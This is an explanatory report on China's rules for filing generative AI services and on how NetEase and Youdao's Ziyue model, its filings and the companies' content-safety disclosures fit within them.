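# NetEase and Youdao under China's generative AI rules: their filings and what they say about content safety

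## What China requires before a generative AI service opens to the public

NetEase is a Chinese internet company best known for online games, and Youdao is its education subsidiary. NetEase's Fuxi AI Lab built a large language model called Yuyan. In July 2023, Youdao launched Ziyue, a family of large language models for education that it calls "Confucius" in its US securities filings. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China usually has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and often has to pass a safety assessment as well. The CAC publishes lists of the services and algorithms that have completed the process.

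Three sets of rules can apply to a generative AI service. The recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, cover algorithms that select, rank or generate content for users. The deep synthesis rules, the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover technology that generates or alters text, sound, images or video. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. The later rules did not replace the earlier ones, so one chatbot can fall under all three, and a company can hold several records for what users see as a single product.

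### Which services the rules cover

A provider has to file only if it offers the service to the public in mainland China and the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity".

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a writing assistant for NetEase's own staff would be exempt. Article 22 also counts companies that supply generative AI through a programming interface (API) as providers, and Article 20 extends the rules to services that reach mainland users from abroad.

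It is less clear which services count as open to the public. Xie and Zhao (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, warn in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that regulators may well treat a tool sold only to businesses as public if the business customer offers it to its own users, as with a customer-service bot. They say the same of test versions with many users.

None of the three sets of rules defines the public-opinion test, so lawyers use the definition in a 2018 regulation on security assessments. It covers forums, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, mini-programs and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people for particular activities. Xie and Zhao advise reading this broadly. In their experience, a service open to unspecified users, or one with a comment or posting function, may already qualify. A service that falls outside the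 test does not need to be filed, but its provider must still follow the rest of the Interim Measures, including the content bans.

### Algorithm filing

Algorithm filing is the oldest of the three procedures, and it is the narrowest because each entry describes one algorithm. Providers of recommendation algorithms that meet the public-opinion test must file. Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules extends this duty to deep synthesis providers and to "technical supporters", the companies that supply them with the technology.

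The company files through the CAC's online system. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on a Guangzhou government website, lists four documents: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and a text for publication. The CAC checks the company's details before the company can file the algorithm.

Article 24 of the recommendation rules requires a provider to file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, and Article 25 gives the regulator thirty working days to process the filing. Xie and Zhao estimate that the process actually takes two to three months, because applicants often have to correct their paperwork. The company then receives a number, which it must display prominently on its website or app with a link to the public entry. That entry covers the algorithm's basic principle, operation,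 uses and purpose, but does not include the self-assessment report.

According to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, a company that acts as both provider and technical supporter files the same algorithm twice, once in each role. A company that buys deep synthesis technology must file as a provider even if its supplier has already filed. A corporate group may file through whichever subsidiary controls the algorithm, so the company name on a registry entry may not match the brand on the app.

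### Generative AI filing

As written, Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that meets the public-opinion test only to carry out a safety assessment and complete algorithm filing under the recommendation rules. In practice, regulators also use Article 17 to require a separate, model-level procedure that Chinese companies call "large-model filing", though no article sets it out.

This is the route for a company that offers its own model to the public. It also catches a company that takes somebody else's filed model and fine-tunes it, according to Cui, Fan and colleagues, in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a compliance guide for providers. They list the core papers:

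- the filing form
- a safety assessment report
- the user agreement
- the rules for annotating training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The Guangzhou guide adds test accounts, some with the company's moderation layer switched on and some without it.

The company submits everything to the internet regulator of its province, which reviews the documents and tests the model. If the regulator is satisfied, it sends the file to the CAC. According to Cui and colleagues, experts there examine the material again, the CAC consults other authorities, including the industry ministry and the police, and the model goes through another round of technical tests. A company that passes receives a filing number and is added to the public list. A company that fails at the CAC has to submit a new filing.

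Cui and colleagues tell providers that they must complete assessment and filing before launch, although the Interim Measures set no separate deadline and the recommendation rules cited in Article 17 would allow ten working days after launch. Cui and colleagues' schedule allots about five months to data preparation, training and tuning before the provider applies. Beijing officials have cut the average review time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

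### Registration

A company that calls a filed model directly, through an API or otherwise, without changing it can register instead of filing. The public-opinion test still applies. The applicant identifies the model it calls, with proof, and submits its user agreement, safety management rules, keyword list, test questions and a way to test the product. The main advantage of registration is that it doesn't require a safety assessment report.

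The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the service. Cui and colleagues say the regulator reports successful cases to the CAC before the applicant receives a "launch number", although the CAC describes registration as the work of local offices. The Interim Measures do not mention registration, so they set no date for it, but the guide treats both registration and filing as steps to settle before launch.

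Anyone checking a product needs to know whether it was filed or registered, because a registered app runs on a model that someone else may have filed, and the safety assessment is part of that filing. If the app's maker later fine-tunes the model, registration is no longer enough.

Since July 2026, providers of AI companions and other services that offer sustained emotional interaction in a human-like persona have also had to send the provincial regulator a safety assessment report at launch. They must do so again in other cases, such as when the service reaches a million registered users. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) note in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that ordinary question-answering tools, customer-service bots and work assistants fall outside these rules.

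### The safety assessment

Providers assess themselves against the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. One NetEase company, Hangzhou NetEase Zhiqi, is among its drafters. The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024, and older company statements may still cite that document.

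The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | privacy, reputation, physical and mental health |
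| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive uses | 2 | inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Before collecting training data, the provider samples each source and must not collect from any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. After collection, it samples the data again and must not train on it if it exceeds the same limit. It then filters all the data. To verify the filtering, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images and so on), and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software also checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

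To test the model's answers, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each remaining risk needs at least 20. The provider should refresh the bank monthly.

Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The model loses marks for refusing questions in the second bank. Without that bank, a developer could pass by making the model decline anything that sounds political. A specialised model may leave subjects that do not concern it out of the second bank, provided they appear in the first.

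Suppose a provider tests the minimum number of questions. A human tester puts 1,000 questions from the main bank to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be safe, so up to 100 may be unsafe. The tester then asks 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which allows 15 errors in each. It can therefore pass these tests with 130 errors in 1,600 questions. It must also reach 90 percent on a separate run of at least 1,000 questions graded by software.

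The 90 percent threshold applies to all the risks combined, with no minimum for any one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 50 on ethnic hatred, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass.

The standard defines generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The pass rate therefore measures the model alone, and people who use it behind keyword filters should see fewer bad answers. This is probably why regulators want test accounts without moderation.

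These numbers come from a recommended standard, which is what the "T" in GB/T means. The 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent pass rate are in its main text, while the sample sizes, the 96 and 98 percent checks and the refusal rates are in an appendix that is informative only. Provinces can be stricter. According to Cui and colleagues, Guangdong asks for at least 200 blocked keywords for every type of discrimination, where the appendix suggests 100. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published an English translation of the standard, says in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they replace their models. The standard tells providers to repeat the assessment after an important update, but this is also a self-assessment.

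### What the CAC publishes

The CAC publishes algorithm entries in numbered batches. It posted its first general list in August 2022 and its first deep synthesis list, which had 41 algorithms, in June 2023.

The CAC keeps a separate list of generative AI services, which it first posted on 2 April 2024 and updates through periodic announcements that link to the cumulative table. Its latest announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dates from 20 November 2026. It added 133 filings and 224 registrations for September and October, and recorded a change to one existing filing. It also repeats the requirement that a live app or function show, prominently or on its product page, the name of the model it uses and the filing or launch number.

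The totals have risen fast. The earlier figures below come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), the compliance guide by Cui and colleagues, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

| Up to | Filed services | Registered apps or functions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
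| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 | Cui and colleagues |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

Translators do not agree on the terms, so English-language reports use them inconsistently. The MLex headline describes China as "registering" 439 services, which this report calls filings.

### Notification or licence?

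The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and the legal texts mostly fit that meaning. The recommendation rules let a provider file after starting the service. Article 23 of the Interim Measures separately requires providers to obtain an administrative licence where another law calls for one, which suggests that filing is not itself a licence. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 provides first for warnings and orders to correct, and for suspension only in serious cases or when a provider refuses to comply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide, accordingly classes the procedure as a business registration requirement.

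In generative AI filing, two levels of government test the model, and either can reject it. Cui and colleagues call filing a key link between research and market access. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules also requires app stores to check an app's assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

The enforcement record is mixed. In a Zhejiang case that the CAC publicised in September 2025, a face-swapping app was removed from the app stores after skipping its safety assessment. Shanghai's regulator opened penalty cases against three websites that had restored generative functions without passing an assessment. But when Jiangsu's regulator found 50 websites and 42 apps without the required filing or registration, it told them to file by a deadline, as an authority would for a late notification. In July 2023, before the Interim Measures were in force, a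 leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps, telling developers that they lacked the necessary licences. The store cited a permit from the industry ministry, so the removals are limited evidence of how the Measures are enforced.

Algorithm filing is close to a notification, though it includes a review. Generative AI filing is in effect a licence, because a provider needs a filing number to launch lawfully and stay in the app stores, and the CAC can withhold it. Registration requires less paperwork, but the provincial regulator can still refuse it.

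### Labels on AI-generated content

Providers that have filed must still label what their services produce. Article 17 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers to put a conspicuous label on chatbot text, synthetic voices, altered faces and similar output wherever it could mislead the public, and Article 18 forbids anyone from removing the label.

More detailed labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Providers now add two kinds of label. The explicit label is text, sound or a graphic that tells the user that AI made the content. The implicit label is in the file's metadata and, as Xie and colleagues explain, includes the provider's name or code and a number for the item, so that a picture can be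 traced to its source after someone crops out the visible mark. Before listing an app, app distribution platforms must also ask whether it generates content with AI and whether its labels are complete.

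## Which NetEase and Youdao services appear in the official lists

Press reports and Youdao's own statements agree on one generative AI filing in the NetEase group, for Ziyue in the autumn of 2023. By then, Ziyue and two Youdao products were on the CAC's list of deep synthesis algorithms.

| Service | Procedure | Batch | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziyue | Algorithm filing (deep synthesis) | Second | 1 September 2023 |
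| Youdao Dictionary | Algorithm filing (deep synthesis) | Second | 1 September 2023 |
| Hi Echo, a spoken-English tutor | Algorithm filing (deep synthesis) | Second | 1 September 2023 |
| Ziyue | Generative AI filing | Second | Reported 6 and 7 November 2023 |

These entries are based on press reports and company statements, not on the CAC's tables. None of the reports includes a filing number or the name of the legal entity that filed, so anyone who needs proof of an entry would need to look up both in the tables.

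### Ziyue's two filings

Youdao launched Ziyue on 26 July 2023, according to TechNode's *NetEase Youdao unveils voice tutoring large language model* (2023). The CAC had posted its first deep synthesis list five weeks earlier, and Ziyue's algorithm filing appeared in the second. Huanqiu's *国内首个教育大模型"子曰"通过备案* (2023), an article on the Global Times website, names Ziyue, Youdao Dictionary and Hi Echo among the products in that batch. It dates the list to August, but Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* gives 1 September.

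The three names may come from fewer than three entries, because an algorithm entry can also list the app or website that uses the algorithm. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the consultancy Trivium China's analysis of the CAC's lists up to April 2025, explains this format. Huanqiu may have counted two products that the CAC listed under a single Ziyue algorithm.

On 6 November, TMTPost's *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) reported that a second batch of about 11 models had completed the generative AI filing process, after about ten in late August. It listed NetEase and the education company TAL among the developers but did not name their models. A day later, Huanqiu identified the models as Youdao's Ziyue and TAL's MathGPT. Huanqiu puts both in the "first batch", meaning the first education models to pass, though they were in the second batch overall.

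Nobody outside the process could check these reports against an official list at the time. According to DataGuidance, the CAC first published its generative AI table in April 2024, with each entry's model name, filing entity, territory and number.

The date on the record may also be earlier than the press reports. Trivium China gives MathGPT's number as Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, which appears to end in a date, 16 October 2023, three weeks before the news. Ziyue's entry may also carry an October date, so November 2023 is reliable only as the date the filing became public.

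### Telling an algorithm filing from a model filing

Digital Policy Alert, a specialist tracker, mixes up the two procedures. The title of its page on the second deep synthesis batch describes the list as "including authorisation to offer AI chatbots to the public", which an algorithm filing does not give. The confusion probably arose because the first generative AI filings had come through only days earlier. A reader who trusted the title and found Ziyue on the September list would wrongly conclude that Youdao had cleared the model-level procedure two months before it did.

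The quickest way to tell the two kinds of filing apart is by their numbers, and TAL has one of each. The generative AI filing number for TAL's MathGPT consists of a place, a name and a date. TAL's algorithm for assessing language learners has a 21-digit number with no name, 110108667686801230015. A number like that doesn't prove that a chatbot has completed generative AI filing.

### What Youdao told investors

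Youdao reported its third-quarter results on 16 November 2023, about ten days after the news of the filing. In the written release, Youdao (2023) quoted its chief executive, Zhou Feng, on the "positive feedback" Ziyue was getting from users, but did not mention a filing or an approval.

Zhou gave analysts more detail the same day. Youdao's *DAO Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) transcript records him announcing the "receipt of relevant filings for our proprietary LLM, Ziyue, this month". He did not name the procedure, but the timing suggests he meant the generative AI filing, because the algorithm filings had been public since 1 September.

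Later in the call, answering a question about Hi Echo, Zhou described the same event as "regulatory approval". TMTPost is similarly inconsistent, using "green light" in its headline but explaining in the text that China uses registration "instead of approvals". Zhou's word is fair because the procedure works much like a licence, but it is not the legal term. Anyone searching the CAC's site for an "approval" of Ziyue will be looking for the wrong document.

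Zhou also told analysts that the filing showed regulators' "acknowledgement of our technological capabilities", but this overstates what it shows. The safety assessment is mostly about harmful content, so an AI tutor could pass without teaching well.

Hi Echo had reached the app stores in October and had more than 100,000 registered users. Zhou said Youdao could distribute the app more widely now that Ziyue had been approved. Huanqiu likewise reported that the filing allowed Youdao to open Ziyue's applications fully to the public. Both statements suggest that Youdao had been restricting distribution until the filing was approved.

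Hi Echo was nonetheless available before anyone reported a generative AI filing for the model behind it. TechNode's *NetEase Youdao releases AI-driven digital human English tutor* (2023) described it on 12 October as an app and a WeChat mini-program in which users could hold open conversations. This does not establish a breach. Article 17 of the Interim Measures, as written, requires a safety assessment and an algorithm filing, and Hi Echo was reportedly in the September batch. Youdao's public record does not show whether it had also completed the safety assessment by October. Judging by the date in MathGPT's number, Ziyue's filing could have been complete within days of the app's release.

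### From a dictionary pen to the record

Youdao sells handheld pens that scan printed text and translate or explain it. A user can trace one of these pens to the official record as follows, with the Dictionary Pen X6 Pro as the example.

1. Youdao introduced the X6 Pro on 9 August 2023. Huanqiu describes it as the first device to carry Ziyue.
2. Zhou told analysts that two of the pen's features, grammar instruction and the Hi Echo tutor, run on Ziyue. When a student scans a multiple-choice question, the model produces a spoken explanation in stages, with the key points, a Chinese translation and an analysis of the choices.
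3. Ziyue has the two filings described above. The name to search for is therefore 子曰, since the lists record algorithms, models and online services, and a search for "X6 Pro" would probably find nothing.
4. The most likely filer is Beijing NetEase Youdao Computer System Co., Ltd. Youdao's *Form 20-F* for 2025 names it as a group company, and Beijing's May 2026 list of education apps, which belongs to a separate procedure, shows it as the provider of two Youdao apps. But the Form 20-F also names Youdao companies in Hangzhou and Guangzhou and another in Beijing, and any of them could have filed.
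5. The CAC's table should settle both the entity and the number. The product page, which has to show the model's name and number, is another place to look.

The trail is solid as far as the third step, and then it depends on the official table.

A launch date is also a poor substitute for a filing date. The X6 Pro pen came out on 9 August, six days before the Interim Measures took effect and about three months before the press reported Ziyue's generative AI filing. A compliance file that used the launch date as the filing date would place the filing before the rules that required it took effect.

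### The rest of the NetEase group

NetEase has many more records than these. Trivium China counted 37 linked to the company as of April 2025, behind only Alibaba and its affiliate Ant (66 combined) and Tencent (52). Trivium attributes the high count to NetEase's many apps and does not treat it as a sign of advanced research. DeepSeek, whose models had surprised the industry a few months earlier, had three records.

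The 37 NetEase records come from both the deep synthesis and the generative AI lists, and Trivium's article does not give the number from each. Across all companies, 3,234 of the 3,739 records in Trivium's data are deep synthesis algorithms, so most of NetEase's are probably algorithm filings too. The 37 records probably cover fewer than 37 distinct products, since some algorithms will appear twice because a company filed them in two roles. Trivium also warns of duplicates and errors in its data, which it checked only by sampling.

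No generative AI or algorithm filing is confirmed for the Fuxi AI Lab's Yuyan model or for NetEase's music, mail and game services, though some of the 37 records may well be theirs. Trivium's full, downloadable spreadsheet lists names, owners, dates and numbers, so it is a good place to start looking for them.

Trivium's 505 records from the generative AI list are only a starting point, because the lists have grown so much. By the end of October 2026, the CAC had 2,200 filings and registrations combined. The deep synthesis batches are also long, with the seventh alone adding 487 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC seventh batch of record information for deep synthesis service algorithms*.

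A search by brand can miss an entry that a subsidiary filed. These legal names are worth trying alongside 子曰 (Ziyue) and 玉言 (Yuyan):

- 北京网易有道计算机系统有限公司 (Beijing NetEase Youdao Computer System)
- 网易（杭州）网络有限公司 (NetEase (Hangzhou) Network)
- 广州网易计算机系统有限公司 (Guangzhou NetEase Computer System)
- 杭州网易雷火科技有限公司 (Hangzhou NetEase Leihuo Technology)

Searching the CAC's tables works better than searching the open web. NetEase runs a large news portal, so a web search for 网易 ("NetEase") and 备案 ("filing") returns many articles on NetEase's site about other companies' filings.

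### NetEase Cloud Music and DeepSeek

NetEase Cloud Music, the group's streaming service, planned in March 2025 to integrate DeepSeek's model. Its position differs from Youdao's because another company built the model. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported in April that DeepSeek was already among the filed services.

If Cloud Music calls DeepSeek's model unchanged, it needs only a registration and would be listed among the registered apps and functions. The public-opinion test probably applies, because the service is open to anyone. If NetEase fine-tuned the model, for example on song lyrics and listeners' comments, it would need its own generative AI filing. The requirement is less clear if NetEase runs an unmodified copy of DeepSeek's open model on its own servers. The Guangzhou guide allows registration for services that call a filed model through an API "or other means",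 which might cover this.

A plan to integrate a model does not show that the feature has launched, and no registration for the feature is confirmed. Ziyue's filing would not cover it, because that filing is for a different model from a different developer.

### Whether the 2023 filing covers later versions of Ziyue

Youdao has kept the name Ziyue while the products and the technology behind it have changed. In August 2025 it presented several new products that run on Ziyue, including an answering pen called Space X, according to China Daily (2025). In June 2026 it released Confucius4-TTS, a speech engine branded as part of "Ziyue 4.0". Readers who search the official table for Ziyue could find the 2023 entry and easily assume that it covers all of these later products and technology.

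Under the rules, providers should keep their filings current. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to procedures for making, changing and cancelling a filing, as do the deep synthesis rules. But the public list does not show whether a provider has repeated its safety assessment after an update.

Formal changes appear to be rare. The CAC's latest announcement recorded only one in two months, among 1,245 filed services. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that, so most new versions must be released without a published change. This is either because regulators treat them as the same service or because providers do not report them, but the announcement does not show which.

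The 2023 filing could plausibly still apply to the Space X pen. The pen answers students' questions, which is close to what Ziyue did at its launch, so a regulator could reasonably see a newer model in that role as an update. Confirming this would require the official entry and any changes to it.

The speech engine is harder to match to an official entry. According to Deep News' *Youdao Unveils Industry-First Accent-Free, Text-Free Voice Cloning Model Supporting 14 Languages*, it can copy a person's voice and make it speak another language without an accent. Voice cloning is a clear example of deep synthesis, and it carries a risk of impersonation that a homework tutor does not. A 2023 entry for a language model is weak evidence that anyone assessed the speech engine. If Youdao offers the engine in a public service in mainland China, the recent deep synthesis batches are the place to look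 for a separate algorithm entry, but none is confirmed.

Youdao also released the engine as open source, so other companies can build it into their own apps. Any company that offers such an app to the public would have to file as a provider itself and could not rely on a filing by Youdao.

### Permits in Youdao's Form 20-F

Youdao's Form 20-F for 2025 does not settle any of these questions, although a quick reading might suggest that a filing is missing. On page 6, Youdao states its belief, based on its Chinese lawyers' opinion, that its subsidiaries and the companies it controls by contract have the licences and permits necessary for their material business in China. It names four:

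- the ICP licence, which covers commercial internet services
- the Publication Operation Permit
- the permit for producing radio and television programmes
- the Commercial Performance License

The four licences listed do not include a generative AI filing. The list is introduced with "including", so the four are examples. All are conventional operating licences, whereas the generative AI procedure is formally a filing, whatever its effect in practice. The omission is therefore unsurprising, and an investor can learn almost nothing about Ziyue from it.

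The statement also excludes matters that Youdao discloses in five risk factors. One concerns AI and warns of changing laws and higher compliance costs. The others cover after-school tutoring, licences in general, online video and data protection. Because of the AI exception, page 6 is not confirmation that every AI service in the group has its paperwork. The exception is not good evidence that a filing is missing either, since Youdao does not identify any AI service there that lacks one.

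Youdao then gives investors broad warnings that it may need further permits or filings in future, that regulators could fine it or suspend operations if it lacks one, and that approvals "may be rescinded even if obtained". On page 24, it also warns of the consequences if it cannot complete all necessary filings. Companies listed in the United States have good reason to write this way, because investors can sue them over risks they failed to disclose. The wording is conditional, so readers can't tell from it whether any filings are outstanding.

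Zhou's remark of November 2023 is stronger evidence on this point than the Form 20-F, because he was reporting something that had already happened to a named model, while the 20-F describes what might go wrong across the whole business. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular Youdao service is on file should ask the company for its filing number rather than rely on the risk factors.

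## What NetEase and Youdao say about content safety and responsible AI

Youdao describes its content controls in its Form 20-F, and NetEase describes the group's AI policies in a yearly environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. Some of these statements describe practices an auditor could check, such as reviewing a course before release. Others state principles, such as fairness, which are much harder to hold a company to. The legal warnings in the Form 20-F don't commit Youdao to anything, because they are meant to inform investors of risks.

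The AI passages in these documents contain no safety test results for Ziyue or Yuyan and no count of harmful answers.

### How Youdao checks its content

Youdao describes its most concrete practices on page 26 of the Form 20-F for 2025. It says that its courses go through several rounds of internal review before general release, and that it monitors live courses and "other content and communications" and promptly removes anything inappropriate or illegal. In a second risk factor on the same page, Youdao mentions procedures for finding and removing such material across its content, including its own quiz banks and what its users produce.

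Neither passage mentions model output. Page 26 most naturally reads as covering courses and material written by humans, because the surrounding text is about people. Youdao warns there that it has limited control over what users, instructors and teaching assistants do in real time and offline. Review before release could not cover Ziyue's answers, since Ziyue composes each one on request. Monitoring could cover them, and "other content and communications" is broad enough to include a student's conversation with Hi Echo.

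Youdao may well filter Ziyue's answers too, since the filing procedure calls for test accounts with the moderation layer switched on, but page 26 is not evidence that it does.

On page 23, Youdao discusses technical faults in its apps and systems, not harmful answers. It mentions "pre-launch testing of new services" and warns that problems may surface only once all its customers have access.

### The AI warnings in the Form 20-F

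In a risk factor on page 25, Youdao says it may have to keep establishing and refining internal governance policies, technical safeguards and compliance procedures for the responsible design, testing and sale of AI. If others see its governance as insufficient, it could face regulatory inquiries, penalties or lawsuits. It could also be harmed by problems with AI systems that third parties build or run, which matters for any product that relies on another company's model.

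Like the permit warnings, this one is conditional, so it does not show which safeguards Youdao already has.

Youdao refers to "AI computing chips" and "AI-enabling infrastructure" but does not name Ziyue or any product. Some of this wording would suit a hardware maker better than an education company, although Youdao does sell devices, and NetEase (2025) says in its ESG report for 2024 that Youdao's X7 dictionary pens contain a custom-designed AI chip. The paragraph still reads like standard legal text, and it is weak evidence of how Youdao manages its own models.

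The AI risk factor on page 24 relates more directly to Youdao's business. In it, Youdao names "Confucius", warns that algorithms may be flawed and data incomplete or biased, and lists the "quality and reliability of outputs" among the problems the industry must solve before generative AI is widely adopted. This is the closest Youdao comes in these passages to acknowledging that its model can be wrong, though the sentence is about generative AI in general. Youdao adds that it cannot assure investors that it will comply with China's AI rules "in a timely manner or at all". It also describes foreign laws, including the EU's AI Act, under which fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. It does not say which of its services, if any, those laws cover.

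These warnings are hard to date from the text alone. Youdao (2025) announced on 15 April 2025 that it had filed its Form 20-F for 2024, and Youdao (2026) announced the next filing exactly a year later. The newest Chinese AI rule on page 24 is the CAC's labelling measures, released on 14 March 2025, a month before the earlier filing, so the 2024 report could have mentioned them too. Only a comparison of the two filings would show whether the responsible-use warning is a new disclosure.

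### AI ethics in NetEase's ESG reports

NetEase's ESG reports cover its subsidiaries, including Youdao. Two searches found no separate ESG report from Youdao.

In its ESG report for 2025, NetEase says on page 21 that it has internal policies on ethics review, which set out review standards, procedures, supervision and evaluation. It names none of them in the English version and one in the Chinese version, 《算法科技伦理审查制度》, roughly "Ethics Review System for Algorithms and Technology". An auditor could ask for that policy by name. NetEase does not say how many reviews it has carried out or whether any product has failed one.

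In 2025 NetEase also added clauses on AI training data to its group-wide data security rules. It requires the data to come from lawful sources and says it works to improve the data's "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Article 7 of the Interim Measures lists the same four qualities in the same order, so NetEase is largely restating a legal duty, though an internal rule gives its staff something specific to follow.

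The games division wrote its own guidelines for labelling AI-generated content. According to the Chinese version, they involve a full inventory of where the division uses generative AI and how it labels the results. The ESG report does not include this inventory, which would help match NetEase's services to the CAC's lists.

NetEase's account of Youdao became narrower between the two reports:

| Subject | ESG report for 2024 | ESG report for 2025 |
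|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Development, design, deployment and use of generative AI | Model development and training |
| Bias | A priority during training | Technical measures to identify and mitigate it |
| Testing | "Compliance testing" | Not mentioned |
| Other risks named | Discrimination, ethics, privacy, data transparency | None |

The omission does not show that Youdao stopped testing, since the later passage is shorter and companies rewrite these sections every year. But of the two reports, only the 2024 one supports the claim that Youdao tests its models for compliance, and it gives no method or result. The games division's entry changed similarly. In 2024 NetEase said that the division's updated guidelines covered safety testing and user oversight, but in 2025 it wrote only about labelling.

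The Chinese version also makes stronger claims than the English one. In Chinese, NetEase says that Youdao identifies and removes (剔除) algorithmic bias and ensures that its AI is safe and fair. In English, it says that Youdao's measures are "designed to identify and mitigate potential algorithmic bias" and to promote safe and fair AI. The English is easier to believe, since no developer can show that it has removed all bias from a language model. NetEase gives no measurements to support either set of claims.

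NetEase backs these policies with staff education. It sends every employee a fortnightly column on compliance in AI-generated content and organises discussions on copyright and data security. These measures are specific, but they do not directly constrain a model.

### Who is responsible

NetEase does not name a committee or executive in charge of AI ethics in that section. For cybersecurity, an information security committee that includes the chief executive runs the programme and reports to the board's audit committee, which oversees it. The same committees may be responsible for the new AI clauses, because those clauses are part of the data security rules, but NetEase does not say so.

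The board's ESG committee is another candidate. According to NetEase's *2025 Annual Report*, its members are the independent directors Alice Yu-Fen Cheng (chair), Grace Hui Tang and Joseph Tze Kay Tong. They help the board identify ESG risks in general. NetEase gives business ethics, cybersecurity and compliance as examples of what the board heard about in 2025, and does not mention AI. NetEase's "ethics & compliance committee" deals with corruption, conflicts of interest and similar misconduct.

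### Figures that do not measure AI safety

NetEase publishes many figures about its services, including some that are not safety results but could be mistaken for them. For example, it reports that Youdao's translation model reached 98 percent accuracy on school mathematics tasks, without identifying the test or the number of questions. This figure measures the model's ability, and a model could solve nearly every mathematics problem correctly and still give a dangerous answer to a question about self-harm.

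Youdao's online-course hotline took more than 200,000 calls in 2025 and had a 98 percent satisfaction rate. NetEase does not say how many callers complained about an AI answer.

Information security certificates, including ISO 27001, cover over 80 percent of NetEase's own operations, and the company ran penetration tests on its products during the year. These are better evidence than a statement of principle, but they concern break-ins and data leaks rather than content safety. MSCI also gives NetEase its highest ESG rating, AAA, but that rating assesses the whole company, not Ziyue.

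### Content moderation in news, music and games

The ESG report for 2025 has a separate passage on content compliance, on page 22, with examples from NetEase's news, music and games businesses but none from Youdao.

- The news service bans violence, pornography, gambling, discrimination and other harmful material, and requires outside contributors to follow the rules before they publish.
- NetEase Cloud Music has a round-the-clock emergency process and uses AI to check audio and lyrics for violations.
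- NetEase Games monitors its games for inappropriate material and misconduct, and shows warnings about voice chat.

The music checks probably cover some AI-generated content, though NetEase does not say so explicitly. Cloud Music has collected more than 50,000 AI-made works through a competition, and a lyrics filter should work whether a person or an AI wrote the song.

According to NetEase's 2024 report, when a user searches Cloud Music for certain words related to self-harm, the app directs them to a page with supportive material and counselling hotline numbers. A similar safeguard would suit a chatbot, but neither year's AI ethics section describes one for Ziyue or for the AI characters in NetEase's games.

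Those characters are themselves a substantial generative AI service. In the mobile game *Sword of Justice*, players talk to characters that run on NetEase's own large language model, and by the time of the 2024 report players had created more than 10 million AI characters. NetEase does not name the model, so it is unclear whether it is Yuyan. NetEase says the characters converse "within defined frameworks", which implies some limits on what they can say, but it does not explain those limits. The passage on moderation in games does not mention the characters' speech.

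NetEase also says its Fuxi lab is moving game characters "toward emotional connection". That phrase could matter to a regulator because of the July 2026 rules on AI companions. Whether a game character counts as an AI companion would depend on how it works and how the regulator reads the rules.

### Subjects outside the search

The search for company statements covered Youdao's Form 20-F and NetEase's annual and ESG reports. It did not include the subjects below, so the companies may have made statements about them that are not reported here.

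- **NetEase Yidun**, the group's content-moderation business. Its product pages are the place to find what it offers to check in users' prompts and models' answers, and what it publishes about generative AI. Marketing of that kind would not show that Ziyue or Yuyan uses Yidun. That would take a statement from the team behind the model, or a customer case that names it.
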